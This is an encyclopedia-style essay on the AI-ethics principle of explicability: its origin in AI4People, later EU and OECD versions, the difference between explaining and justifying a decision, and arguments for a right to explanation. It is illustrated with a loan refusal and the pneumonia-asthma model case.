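# Explicability in AI: What Explaining an Opaque Machine-Learning Decision Would Require

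## What the demand for explicability says

Explicability is an ethical principle requiring that people be able to understand how an artificial intelligence (AI) system reaches its decisions, and that some person or organisation answer for how it works. The name dates from 2018, though the idea was already in circulation. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, found versions of it at Microsoft, Google and the World Economic Forum, and in the European Union's draft ethics guidelines. People agree much less on what would satisfy the principle when nobody, including the system's builders, can follow how the system works.

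In a hypothetical case, a woman applies to her bank for a loan. Her application shows that debt payments take up 45 per cent of her income, a high debt-to-income ratio, and it also includes her postcode. The bank runs the application through a model trained on earlier loans, and the output is a refusal. A loan officer passes this on to her, but when she asks why, neither the officer nor the model's developers can tell her.

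### Written rules and learned models

Automation alone would not have produced this situation. Suppose the bank had used an older kind of program, in which an employee had written a rule denying loans to anyone whose debt payments exceed 40 per cent of income. The applicant's debt is then a consideration, a fact that counts for or against the decision, because the employee included it in the rule. The officer can find the reason by reading the program. The rule may be a poor one, and the 40 per cent threshold may be arbitrary, but the bank can tell the applicant what the rule was and can find the person who set it.

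In machine learning the developers do not write the rule. They have a computer adjust the system's parameters, the numbers inside it, on examples. Kirat, Tambou and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems*, describe the procedure with loan repayment as one of their cases. The bank starts from a file of $n$ past loans. For each borrower $i$ it holds a set of facts $x_i$, such as debt history and occupation, and a label $y_i$ that records whether the borrower repaid. The developers choose a family of candidate models $\mathcal{H}$ and a loss function $l$, which puts a number on how far a prediction lies from what really happened. The computer then looks for the model $h$ in that family with the smallest average loss on the old loans:

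$$\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} l(h(x_i), y_i)$$

No term in the expression represents a reason. Any adjustment that brings the predictions closer to the record counts as an improvement, whatever pattern in the data it exploits. The search ends with a set of numbers that nobody chose individually.

How well people can follow the result depends on the type of model. A short decision tree (debt above this level, go left; less than two years in the job, go left again) is an interpretable model, meaning one simple enough for a person to trace. A deep neural network is usually an opaque model. It passes the applicant's details through many layers of arithmetic, and there may be no single number in those layers that represents "too much debt". Robbins is referring to networks like this when he writes that we do not know the reasons for a specific decision.

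Secrecy is a different problem from opacity. The bank may well keep its model from competitors, but its own developers have the code and can print out every parameter. They can rerun the application and get the same refusal. They can also explain that the parameters have their values because those values gave the smallest loss on the old loans. But that explanation is the same for every applicant, so she can't learn from it why she was refused. The reason may have been her debts, or it may have been her postcode, acting as a proxy for ethnicity. For Robbins, the demand for explicability rests on the ethical worry that a decision may be based on unethical or plainly irrelevant considerations without anybody knowing.

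Developers can still account for many of the choices behind an opaque system. *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics* (Cheon, 2025) describes the steps behind a loan system, in which people define the problem, collect the data, build a model, train and test it, and put it to use. They make consequential choices at each step. Kirat and colleagues reproduce a comparison of lending models that differ in how many Black applicants they turn away and in the expected value of the loans they grant. A bank that adopts one of these models accepts its trade-off between the two, knowingly or not, and somebody there can answer for that choice even if nobody can explain any individual refusal.

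### Origin and wording

The word "explicability", as a principle of AI ethics, comes from AI4People, a forum of European institutions, companies, civil society organisations and media that started work in February 2018. Its scientific committee had twelve experts and was chaired by the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi. The committee compared the 47 principles in six existing statements, including the Asilomar AI Principles and a list from a House of Lords committee, in *AI4People—An Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018). It found that most of the material fitted under four headings long familiar from bioethics: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm), autonomy (let people decide for themselves) and justice (treat people fairly and share the benefits).

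The documents also referred to a need to understand AI decision-making and to hold someone to account for it, under names such as "transparency", "accountability" and "intelligibility". Medical ethics had no principle covering this need, so the committee added a fifth. In the white paper version, AI4People (2019) described the addition as required "to capture the novel ethical challenges posed by AI". According to Floridi and colleagues, these challenges are novel because the workings of AI are often invisible or unintelligible to everyone except, at best, the most expert observers, while a small number of people design technology that changes the lives of nearly everyone else.

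Floridi and colleagues attach a question to each half of the principle: "how does it work?" for intelligibility, and "who is responsible for the way it works?" for accountability. They call the first epistemological, since it concerns knowledge, and the second ethical. A system can have either one without the other. The bank's board could accept full responsibility for the lending model, and pay compensation for its mistakes, without knowing why the model refused any applicant. An outside researcher could work out exactly how the model treats postcodes while the bank and its software supplier each insist that the other is responsible.

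Floridi and colleagues present explicability as a principle that enables the other four principles. To know whether AI does good or harm, people must be able to see what it is doing. To decide sensibly whether to hand a decision over to a machine, they must know how it would act in their place. Justice requires that the people and organisations behind a system answer for a bad outcome, which takes some understanding of why it happened. This argument for explicability would weaken if the other four could be secured in some other way, and critics have looked for such ways.

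In the fourth of the article's twenty recommendations, Floridi and colleagues make a practical demand for "a framework to enhance the explicability of AI systems that make socially significant decisions". They say the framework should centre on individuals' ability to get "a factual, direct, and clear explanation of the decision-making process", and that this matters "especially" when the consequences are unwanted. They expect different industries to need different frameworks, and want professional associations to help experts in science, business, law and ethics write them.

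Each of the three adjectives adds a separate requirement, but the qualifying phrases matter just as much. "Socially significant" excludes trivial uses of AI. The article does not define the phrase, but it names automated decisions about parole and creditworthiness as uses that are commonplace but still significant, so the loan refusal clearly qualifies. "Especially" is weaker than "only", so a person could also ask for an explanation of a decision that went well. The article also does not specify who must find the consequences unwanted. The refusal is unwelcome to the applicant but may be what the bank hoped for.

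The phrase "the decision-making process" is also ambiguous. The bank could describe how it handles applications in general, including the data it collects, the tests it ran and the officer who signs the letter, and claim to have explained its process. But the applicant wants to know why the bank refused her. The justice argument tends to support her reading, since it depends on why a particular outcome arose.

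Floridi and colleagues address the accountability half of explicability in neighbouring recommendations. They propose legal procedures that let courts scrutinise algorithmic decisions, and a redress process that clearly assigns accountability to people or organisations, perhaps with an ombudsperson for AI. They expect any such redress process to rely on the explanations that the fourth recommendation would secure.

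The principle of explicability does not specify how binding it is. Cheon notes that it could be read as an exceptionless requirement, as a recommendation to prefer explicable systems, or as a claim that using inexplicable ones is wrong in certain settings. He proposes treating it as a *prima facie* duty, which holds unless a weightier duty overrides it, and applying it only in morally significant situations. This fits the framework well, since ethicists usually understand the four bioethical principles the same way. Much of the dispute would then be about which duties are weightier.

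### Later versions

While AI4People was at work, the European Commission appointed the 52-member High-Level Expert Group on AI to write ethics guidelines. The group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) adopts all five of AI4People's principles and credits AI4People with them. It glosses explicability as "Operate transparently" and divides it differently, into technological transparency, which means that people with varying levels of expertise can audit and comprehend a system, and business model transparency, which means that people know what its developers and operators intend. The draft also makes explicability a precondition of informed consent and lets individuals and groups request evidence of the baseline parameters and instructions behind a decision. A footnote slightly misstates AI4People's concept as combining intelligibility and explainability, rather than intelligibility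 and accountability.

The group presented the final text on 8 April 2019, after receiving more than 500 comments. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) contain seven requirements, and the two halves of explicability fall under separate ones. The transparency requirement says organisations should explain systems and their decisions "in a manner adapted to the stakeholder concerned", while the accountability requirement covers auditing and redress. Explicability remains an underlying principle, but the group accepts that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a particular output. For these "black box" cases it accepts other measures instead, such as traceable records, audits and openness about what the system can do, provided that the system as a whole respects fundamental rights. AI4People's recommendation has no such alternative. Under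 the guidelines, how much explicability a case needs depends on the context and on how serious an error would be.

The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, states in *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* that those who build or run AI systems should provide meaningful information, "appropriate to the context, and consistent with the state of art". This information should foster a general understanding of AI systems and make people aware that they are dealing with one. "Where feasible and useful", it should tell those affected, in plain terms, about the data, factors, processes or logic behind an output, so that they can understand it. It should also enable people harmed by an output to challenge it. The document does not use the word "explicability", and the OECD lists accountability as a separate principle.

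The words "where feasible and useful" qualify the explanation, not the means of challenge. Read literally, this wording would let the bank plead that it has no feasible way to explain its model, but the bank would still owe the applicant enough information to contest the refusal. It is hard to see what that information would be without the factors that counted against her. The OECD's commentary eases the tension by asking for those factors only "to the extent practicable". It also warns that requiring explainability can reduce accuracy, because developers may have to limit the variables to a number that people can understand, and that the expense may fall hardest on small firms. The principle does not generally require disclosure of source code, which would be of little use to the applicant anyway.

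Other bodies have set the scope of the demand differently. Robbins quotes the Public Voice, a coalition set up by a privacy organisation, which claims that all individuals have a right to know the basis of any AI decision that concerns them, significant or not. The Asilomar principles are much narrower on this point, holding that if a system causes harm, it should be possible to find out why. Robbins doubts that the drafters of such principles mean to cover every use of AI, but complains that their wording either does so or leaves it unclear when the principle applies. None of these texts is law, and the binding rules have their own wording.

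### Neighbouring terms

Writers on AI often use four words as if they were interchangeable.

- Explicability is the ethical demand itself, with its two halves of intelligibility and accountability.
- Transparency is openness about a system and how people made it; the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, applies the term both to the process behind a system and to the content and justification of its outcomes.
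- Interpretability is a property of a model, which has it when its form is simple enough for people to follow directly.
- Explainability is the possibility of giving an account of how a system arrived at an output, and for an opaque model this usually means a post-hoc explanation, one that a second method produces after the fact.

In the loan case, the bank could be highly transparent, publishing its training data and test results, and still be unable to explain a particular refusal. Robbins makes the same point about training data in general. The bank could also switch to a short decision tree, which is interpretable, and still fall short of explicability if no one there accepts responsibility for the tree.

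### Where the disagreement lies

There are three main views on whether to require explanation. The first is that people who face significant decisions should be able to get an explanation, and that a bank unable to explain its refusals should not use an opaque model to make them. The second, held by Robbins, is that the requirement is misdirected because the thing that needs explaining is a particular decision, whoever or whatever made it. He draws conclusions from this about where machine learning belongs. The third is that people may rely on a system without knowing how it works if careful trials show that it is accurate and safe for its purpose.

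These views differ partly on technical questions. It is uncertain whether the patterns in a learned model match any concepts people have, such as debt or reliability, and whether the explanations that current methods generate accurately describe what the model did. The views also differ on what explanations are for. If people can control a system without explanations, the case for requiring them rests on other grounds. If they cannot, it matters whether the bank owes the explanation to the officer who uses the model or to the woman it turned down.

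## Explanation and justification

If the applicant asks the bank, "Why did you refuse me?", it could give at least three kinds of answer. It could describe the computation that led from the numbers in her application to a result above the cut-off for refusal. It could name the considerations that weighed against her, such as her debt or her postcode. Or it could give reasons why refusing her was right, for instance that people who already spend 45 per cent of their income on debt payments often cannot manage another loan. The first two answers are explanations, accounts of why the decision came out as it did. The third is a justification, which could be correct even if none of its reasons influenced the model.

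### How and why

Robbins uses a family example to distinguish the mechanism of an action from the considerations behind it. When he asks why his daughter hit her brother, he wants to hear that her brother had taken her favourite stuffed animal, not that she raised her right arm and moved it forward at high velocity. Both accounts are true, but only the one about the toy gives him a reason he can evaluate.

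His technical example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat leading players of the board game Go. To choose a move, the program simulates many continuations of the game from the current position. For each move it tries, it records how many simulations passed through that move and how favourable they looked on average. When the search ends, it plays the move with the highest count. Robbins accepts this as an account of how the program arrives at a move, but it leaves out the features of the move that contributed to the choice. If a developer reported that 60,000 simulations passed through the chosen move and 20,000 through its nearest rival, a Go player would still not know whether the move protected a weak position or prepared an attack.

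Considerations are still causes. The stolen toy helped to cause the blow, and if the postcode tipped the model towards refusal, it was one of the causes of the refusal. Naming the postcode describes that cause in terms that let people judge it. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) draws on a related distinction from philosophy between full scientific explanations, which cover the whole causal chain and appeal to general laws, and everyday explanations, which cover only why a particular thing happened. It concludes that people who call for explainable AI are in effect asking for everyday explanations.

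Asking why a decision was made can also mean asking either which consideration was used or why that consideration should count. *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* (Doran, Schulz and Besold, 2017) claims that even the rules in a decision tree show only how a decision is made. Robbins holds that hand-written rules make the reasons for a decision explicit. The bank's old 40 per cent rule identifies the consideration, which is all Robbins requires, but it does not include the reason why debt above 40 per cent should count against an applicant. To provide a line of reasoning, Doran and colleagues propose connecting the system to a store of knowledge about its subject.

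A good track record provides neither the mechanism nor the considerations. Robbins imagines someone defending an AlphaGo move on the ground that the program is very good at Go, and compares this with a case from surgery. The best heart surgeon in the world leaves a sponge in a patient. When a nurse asks why, someone replies that it was good to leave it there because the best surgeon made the decision. This reply doesn't explain why the sponge was left, and it fails as a justification because everyone can see that the sponge should not be there. The surgeon's record was a reason to let her operate and to expect good choices from her, but the facts about this choice override that expectation once people know them. Similarly, a loan model's test results may be good grounds for using it, as the third of the main views holds, but they would look just as good even if the model had refused an applicant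 because of her postcode.

### Reasons that motivate and reasons that favour

Philosophers had worked out much of this for human action before anyone applied it to machine learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes a motivating reason, for which someone acts, from a normative reason, a fact that favours the act. In its example, the Chancellor, Britain's finance minister, introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason to introduce it. A corrupt Chancellor might introduce it because her husband's low-sugar drinks company will profit. That motive doesn't favour the tax, though the effect on obesity still does. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy, in *Practical Reality* (2000), treats the distinction as one between two questions, what moved someone to act and whether they had good reason to. Sometimes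 a single fact answers both.

Robbins writes that reasons absent from the explanation of a decision may still justify it, citing Dancy's book and Stephen Darwall's article "Desires, Reasons, and Causes" (2003). His example is a chess player who makes a move because it leaves the board looking more balanced. That explains the move but doesn't justify it, since visual balance has no bearing on winning. Yet the move may be the best one available, in which case facts about the position justify it even though the player never thought of them. Robbins adds that nobody should take this player's advice on a later move. What produced a decision therefore matters in practice even when the decision was right, because a good result reached on bad grounds is poor evidence about the next case.

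Some reasons explain an act without either favouring it or motivating anyone. Othello kills Desdemona because he falsely believes that she has been unfaithful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her supposed infidelity motivates him, the fact that he believes in it explains the killing, and nothing favours the killing. Similarly, suppose the bank's file puts the applicant's debt payments at 45 per cent of her income when the true figure is 25. The entry explains the refusal but cannot justify it, because only what is true can favour an action. An explanation that named the figure would at least let her spot the mistake.

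It is doubtful that a lending model has motivating reasons, since on most accounts a person must at least believe something in order to act on it. The loan officer's motivating reason for sending the refusal was that the model recommended it. The postcode might therefore explain the refusal without being anybody's reason for it. The corrupt Chancellor could confess her motive under questioning. But if none of the bank's staff knew that the model relied on the postcode, even their honest answers would not reveal this, and someone would have to study the model to find out.

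### Four versions of the refusal

Whether the considerations were sound is a separate question from whether the refusal was right. A consideration is sound here if it is a fact about the applicant that bears on whether the bank should lend to her. The refusal is right if, given all the facts, the bank should not have lent. The loan case therefore has four versions, one for each combination of answers to the two questions.

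| Considerations | Refusal | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Right | The model refused her because of her debts, and she could not have kept up the payments. |
| Sound | Wrong | The model refused her because of her debts, but most of them end next month, which the form did not ask about. |
| Unsound | Right | The model refused her because of her postcode, though with her debts she could not have kept up the payments anyway. |
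| Unsound | Wrong | The model refused her because of her postcode, and she would have repaid without trouble. |

An explanation that names the considerations behind a loan refusal shows whether the applicant's debt or her postcode produced it. It does not show whether she could have repaid, and the bank will rarely find out, because nobody observes how a refused applicant would have handled the loan. A decision based on sound considerations can also be wrong. When her debts are about to end, they still count against lending, but another consideration outweighs them. Philosophers call a reason like her debt *pro tanto*, meaning that it counts to some extent but other reasons can defeat it.

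A correct refusal based on the applicant's postcode is like the well-placed chess move. In a harsher example from Robbins, an algorithm flags a person as a dangerous criminal because of race, and the person is in fact dangerous. He says the person's dangerousness justifies the classification, although the explanation does not. By the same reasoning, the bank could set aside its first decision, examine the applicant's debts and refuse her again, this time with a justification. It could not present the first refusal as a judgement about her debts. The model could also go on refusing solvent people who live near her until someone changed it.

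An explanation can therefore defeat a claim that a decision was justified. Suppose the bank has told the applicant that it refused her because of her debts, and that this was reasonable. If an explanation shows that her debts made no difference and that her postcode determined the decision, that finding alone defeats the bank's claim.

An explanation of what the model did cannot settle whether its grounds were good enough. If the explanation shows that the applicant's debts decided the outcome, the bank must still show that 45 per cent is too much and that nothing in her favour outweighed it. It must also show that the list of considerations is complete, since omitting the postcode could make a bad decision look respectable. The standards for judging the grounds have to come from lending practice, law or ethics.

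Robbins's courtroom example has the same structure. A judge asks a police officer why he calls a convicted woman high-risk. The judge may accept the label if the officer answers that she threatened further harm while in custody, but should reject it if he answers that she is dark-skinned and menacing to look at. In both cases, the judge supplies the standard for whether the reason is acceptable. Robbins writes at one point that we want the algorithm to "justify itself", but his example requires only that the judge learn which considerations it used.

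The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), also separates explanation from justification. Its *What goes into an explanation?* tells organisations to explain the reasoning behind a particular outcome in everyday language, and says they may also need to confirm that the outcome meets the criteria they set when designing the system. Even that confirmation would not fully justify the outcome, because the bank's criteria might be bad.

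### Factual, direct and clear

Floridi and colleagues demand a "factual, direct, and clear" explanation but do not define the three words. One can read them as conditions that a given explanation either meets or fails, though other readings are possible.

An explanation is factual if it names what produced the output. A statement can be true of the applicant without meeting this standard, since her debts may be high and still have played no part in the refusal. If the bank names debt as the cause, its developers can rerun the application with lower debt and see whether it is still refused. But if her debt and her postcode were each sufficient for a refusal, changing only one would not change the result, so the developers would have to change both to discover that either mattered.

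A direct explanation is about the particular decision. A general description of the system does not qualify, and neither does a plausible substitute, such as the usual reasons for refusing similar applicants. Robbins discusses a 2015 incident in which Google's image software labelled two young Black people as gorillas. He imagines Google explaining that features of the image correlated highly with training images classified as gorillas. Google could say the same about any label by changing the word "gorillas", so nobody could use the explanation to find out what went wrong with this photograph.

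An explanation is clear only if its recipient can use it. A medical system might produce a heat map showing which parts of a brain scan contributed most to a tumour diagnosis. Robbins expects that a physician could evaluate such a map but a patient would find it useless. Doran and colleagues similarly observe that doctors tell patients the main findings but give other doctors the technical steps from test results to diagnosis. Anyone testing an explanation for clarity must therefore first establish who will receive it and what that person needs to do with it.

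An explanation can meet some of the conditions without meeting them all. A full trace of the applicant's case would list every parameter and every intermediate number between her application and the refusal. It would be factual and direct, but neither she nor the officer could use it. If the officer guesses and writes "too much debt", the letter is clear and concerns the right decision, but it may not be factual. The developers' statement that the parameters gave the smallest loss on the old loans is factual and reasonably clear, but not direct.

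Simplified accounts are harder to classify. Much research on explainable AI involves building a simple model that approximates a complicated one. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare these simple models to Newtonian physics, which works for most everyday engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. A simple account of the applicant's refusal might be accurate for people whose applications closely resemble hers and wrong for everyone else. An expert who knows where the approximation fails can use it well, but a lay person who does not may be misled. Mittelstadt and colleagues also point out that an account of one decision, even if accurate, is not evidence that the model as a whole is acceptable.

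An explanation can meet all three conditions without justifying the decision. Suppose the bank writes to the applicant: "We refused you because of your postcode. With the same income and debts and an address across the river, you would have got the loan." If this is true, it is factual, direct and clear, and it may also be an admission of discrimination. Her objection to the refusal would rest on the principle of justice, and the explanation allows her to raise it. This fits the view of Floridi and colleagues that explicability enables the other four principles.

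### What an opaque decision lacks

An explanation can meet all three conditions and still leave the applicant with a grievance, so perhaps she wanted something else. In *Deep opacity in AI*, Müller (2025) argues that the worry about opacity ultimately stems from the human practice of explaining and justifying what we do. When a person learns only that a system has rejected her credit card application and asks why, he writes, she suspects that the criteria were wrong and wants a justification in terms of reasons, not just the causes.

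Müller supports this with a change in how philosophers define opacity. Paul Humphreys (2009) called a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Juan Durán and Nico Formanek (2018) revised the definition, so that a process is opaque to a person who cannot access and survey all the steps of the justification. Müller considers the later version better focused. He wants the people who use an AI system to be able to explain the decisions they based on it. He does not expect the system to give its own reasons, which would take far more moral autonomy than people now attribute to such systems. He also does not demand complete transparency, because people expect only limited justification from one another, though they expect more when the stakes are higher.

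He also sorts opacity by who lacks the knowledge:

- In shallow opacity the applicant does not know why the system refused her, but the bank could find out.
- In standard opacity the experts cannot tell either, as with many neural networks.
- In deep opacity no expert could possibly know, because the question is what a body of data might reveal under future methods or in combination with other data.

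Deep opacity gives Müller's thesis its best support. If the bank asks the applicant for permission to keep her records, nobody can tell her what someone might one day learn about her from them, and Müller concludes that she cannot give informed consent. The bank and the applicant lack the grounds for a judgement they need to make, and there is no past computation to explain.

But the thesis goes too far if it is meant to cover every request for an explanation. According to Mittelstadt and colleagues, the subject of a decision may want to know whether she is being treated fairly and what she could do differently to get a better result next time. The first question is a request for justification, but the second is about what the model responds to, and an accurate answer to it would be worth having even if the model's criteria were indefensible. People may also want an explanation when they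 have no grievance. Robbins suggests that if a model forecast the weather very accurately, people might want to know which considerations it used simply to learn more about the weather.

Someone who cannot follow a model may also still be able to justify its result. The bank might show that nobody with the applicant's debts should receive a loan, without knowing how its model reached the refusal. Müller could reply that an officer who merely passed on the output did not decide on those grounds, so those grounds cannot justify what she did. That reply works if the complaint is about how the bank decided, but has less force if the complaint is that the applicant should have had the loan.

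Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue against the usual view that neural networks are already explainable. They apply four established accounts of scientific explanation to an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms by breast density, a risk factor for cancer. In testing, the network matched expert assessments 77 per cent of the time when choosing among four categories, and 87 per cent of the time when separating only dense from non-dense tissue.

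On the oldest of the four accounts, the deductive-nomological one, to explain an event is to deduce it from laws or law-like statements together with particular facts. For a mammogram, the facts include the numbers that make up the image. The law-like statements describe how the network's weights turn those numbers into an output, and add the rule that the image goes into the most probable class. The classification follows by deduction. The loan refusal has an explanation of the same form. Let $x$ be the application, $f_\theta$ the function that the model's parameters $\theta$ define, and 0.5 the score above which the bank refuses. If the applicant scores 0.71, then:

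$$f_\theta(x) = 0.71 \;\text{ and }\; 0.71 > 0.5, \;\text{ therefore refuse.}$$

The other three accounts also apply. A statistical explanation would cite the training procedure and the data to show why accurate outputs are probable. A causal one would trace the signals from node to node, and a mechanistic one would describe the network's parts and what each does between input and output.

Erasmus and colleagues argue that these explanations remain explanations however complex they are. A deduction with millions of premises, for example, is still a deduction. But complexity can prevent understanding, which requires both an explanation and a person able to grasp it, so an engineer may understand a network that a radiologist does not. Their remedy is interpretation, which they define as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. The interpreter might restrict the explanation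 to a single patient's image, or approximate the network with a decision tree. They accept a trade-off here, because a tree that closely matches a useful network tends to be very large, and cutting it down makes it less accurate.

Erasmus and colleagues concede that their view lets in many unsatisfying explanations, and some philosophers hold that nothing counts as an explanation unless it suits its audience. The choice of definition matters little here. Under the three conditions, a list of all the weights and inputs is factual and direct but unclear, and Erasmus and colleagues could agree with that description. Their difference with Müller matters more. An opaque decision can leave a loan applicant with neither an understanding of it nor a justification for it, and providing one does not provide the other. A clearer version of the list might show her that her postcode decided the matter,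 and she would then understand the refusal but still have no justification for it. Equally, the bank could prove that her debts ruled out a loan without making the model any easier to understand.

Interpretation may also fall short of what Robbins asks for, because a simpler account of the computation still describes how the output arose, and he wants the considerations behind it. The developers of the loan model may be able to get from such an account to the considerations, because debt and postcode are inputs they can vary. But a mammogram enters the network as pixel values, and no radiologist regards a single pixel as a reason for anything. Erasmus and colleagues describe an explanation that contains an unfamiliar variable, $v$, which an interpreter replaces with "radiologically white tissue" after investigating how the system was set up. The radiologist then has a consideration she can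 assess, provided that $v$ does stand for white tissue.

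## The case for requiring explanation

A radiologist can check a classification if she knows which consideration it was based on, but that doesn't by itself give anyone a duty to tell her. The view that a bank should explain its refusals or stop using an opaque model depends on the stronger claim that people are wronged, or run a serious risk, when no explanation is available. Defenders of this view often start with an argument from autonomy.

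### Autonomy

An opaque lending model affects the autonomy of both the loan officer and the applicant. The officer has to decide which applications to leave to the model. In a 2019 article that Cheon quotes, Floridi and Josh Cowls write that people should retain "the power to decide which decisions to take", and give it up only where something such as efficacy outweighs the loss of control. An officer who knows nothing about what the model responds to can hardly tell which applications it is likely to get wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether she needs explanations to do this or could keep control in other ways.

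The applicant, who has not delegated anything, needs to know what to do next and whether the refusal was a mistake. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) bases the most developed version of the autonomy argument on this need, which she calls an interest in informed self-advocacy. This interest covers having a say in the rules, planning around them, and holding decision-makers to account when they apply the rules wrongly or unfairly.

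Her example of a person without these abilities is Josef K., in Kafka's novel *The Trial*, who is arrested, never told the charge, and executed a year later. He had no way to follow rules he did not know or to contest a charge he was never told. Her real example is IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to identify poorly performing teachers and used in deciding whom to dismiss. The model was complex and its developer kept the details private, so the dismissed teachers could find no one to tell them why they had lost their jobs.

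Vredenburgh's argument for a right to explanation covers only institutions that are both hierarchical and non-voluntary. An institution is hierarchical if some people set rules for others, and non-voluntary if people cannot avoid it or if it distributes goods too important to forgo. She follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in treating a right as a limit on decision-makers' discretion. To establish a right to explanation, she has to show that it protects a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, does so better than the alternatives, and imposes no burden that anyone could reasonably reject.

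The cost condition causes the most trouble. A detailed explanation of a complex model would be accurate, but only experts could use it, and a simple one might leave out what mattered. The bank could tailor an explanation to each applicant's needs, but Vredenburgh thinks this would cost decision-makers too much. She argues that they owe people only a high-level description of the rules and the main reasons for them, general information about what tends to bring about the outcome that the rules reward, and access to free experts. These experts would do what caseworkers do in a welfare office. She cites a pilot scheme in Indiana that automated decisions about welfare eligibility. Claimants received notices of a "failure to cooperate" but no longer had a caseworker they could ring to find out which signature or document was missing.

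Under this proposal, the bank would tell the applicant that it weighs debts against income, why it does so, and what generally helps people repay loans. In the terms used above, the bank would be stating its considerations and justifying their use. This would help her plan, but it may not be a direct explanation, because it describes how the bank tends to decide rather than what happened in her case. If the postcode matters for only a few applicants, a simplified rule could easily omit it. Vredenburgh relies on the free experts to fill this gap. An adviser who sees many refused applicants could notice that they live in the same streets, and the bank would then have to justify its practice. But that would take time and enough complaints, and it would not help someone whose case was unusual.

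She does accept that the right sometimes rules out opaque models when the stakes are high, the institution is distributing harms or entitlements, and people have no opportunity to learn how to conform to the rules. When an institution distributes benefits, such as jobs, she allows more abstract explanations, provided that they leave competitors equally well informed. Credit is her example of an entitlement, so a credit applicant has the stronger claim.

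### Answering for a decision

People expect those with power over them to give the grounds for a decision to someone who may question those grounds, and to change the decision if the grounds turn out to be bad. Explanation would add little if accountability meant only that the bank paid for its model's mistakes. But when the bank refuses an applicant without explanation, it offers no grounds that it could defend or the applicant could specifically challenge.

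In Cheon's medical example, an algorithm diagnoses a patient with skin cancer. The algorithm is more accurate than people, but the doctor does not understand how it works or when to rely on it. Cheon asks how she could then be responsible to her patient for accepting the diagnosis. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, which collects arguments on both sides, includes the related argument that a clinician violates due diligence if she treats a patient based on a prediction without knowing the factors behind it. This argument is strongest when she could have found out those factors. If nobody can, the failure of diligence may lie with the hospital that bought the system.

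The argument also has a political version. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, reports the philosopher Seth Lazar's view that automated decision-making intensifies existing relations of power and must therefore meet a publicity requirement. Those who authorise the use of power must be able to determine that it is being used legitimately and with proper authority, and Lazar thinks they cannot do so without explanations. *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes a similar "political response" to critics of explainability, which holds that AI in high-stakes settings must be explainable to meet basic standards of legitimacy. The argument applies even to correct decisions, so a parole board that was right to keep someone in prison but could not say why it had done so would still fail the requirement.

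It is less clear how much a person needs to know to hold someone to account. In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled service jobs he was qualified for, and every employer rejected him. All the applications included a personality test, and a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Doctors had diagnosed him with bipolar disorder about eighteen months earlier. His father filed a discrimination complaint with the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, using only the test score as evidence. He did this without an explanation of the decisions, but Vredenburgh points out that he was a retired lawyer. Most people in his position would not have known that they had grounds to complain. Someone who learns that her credit score cost her a job is unlikely to know that employers use such scores as a proxy for trustworthiness, or that the proxy is doubtful. She needs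 to know why the employer thinks the score is relevant before she can dispute it.

Vredenburgh's other example suggests that a general explanation can be enough. The Australian government used an algorithm to detect welfare overpayments and send out debt notices automatically. It spread each person's reported annual income evenly across the year's fortnights. People with seasonal work therefore appeared to have earned money in fortnights when they had earned nothing, and many received notices for debts they did not owe. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct the mistakes without explanations of their individual cases. But the method was simple averaging, which a newspaper could describe in a sentence. A bank that uses a neural network has no such formula to publish, only approximations of what the network does, so the example supports her proposal less well for the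 systems that people worry about most.

### An accurate model with a dangerous pattern

Explanations can also reveal a bad consideration before anyone acts on it. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts the standard example, a mid-1990s project on the treatment of pneumonia. Researchers from several institutions wanted to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Outpatient care would save money and be safer for low-risk patients, because hospitals are dangerous, especially for people with weak immune systems.

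Neural networks were the most accurate models. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On one dataset the networks scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard method that gives each factor a weight and adds up the results. The project nevertheless chose logistic regression for use on real patients.

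The reason was a rule produced by another method the researchers were testing, which was less accurate but generated rules people can read. According to the rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying than other patients. Any doctor would expect the opposite, but the pattern was in the data. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that fewer of them died. In the lecture slides *Transparent ML*, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

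The rule was therefore correct about the patients in the records:

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma, usual care}) \;<\; P(\text{death} \mid \text{no asthma, usual care})$$

But a hospital deciding whom to admit needs a different quantity, $P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma, treated at home})$, and the records held little information about that. If the hospital had acted on the prediction and sent asthmatics home, it would have withdrawn the care that made the prediction true. Testing the model on other patients from the same records would not have exposed the problem, because those patients had also received the usual care and a model that rated asthmatics as low-risk would have scored well.

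The researchers concluded that the neural networks, trained on the same data, must have learned the same pattern. They knew ways to correct this, such as removing asthma from the inputs or retraining without asthmatic patients. They rejected the networks because there might be other patterns that they had not found. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The logistic regression model had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could see its weight on asthma and change it from negative to positive.

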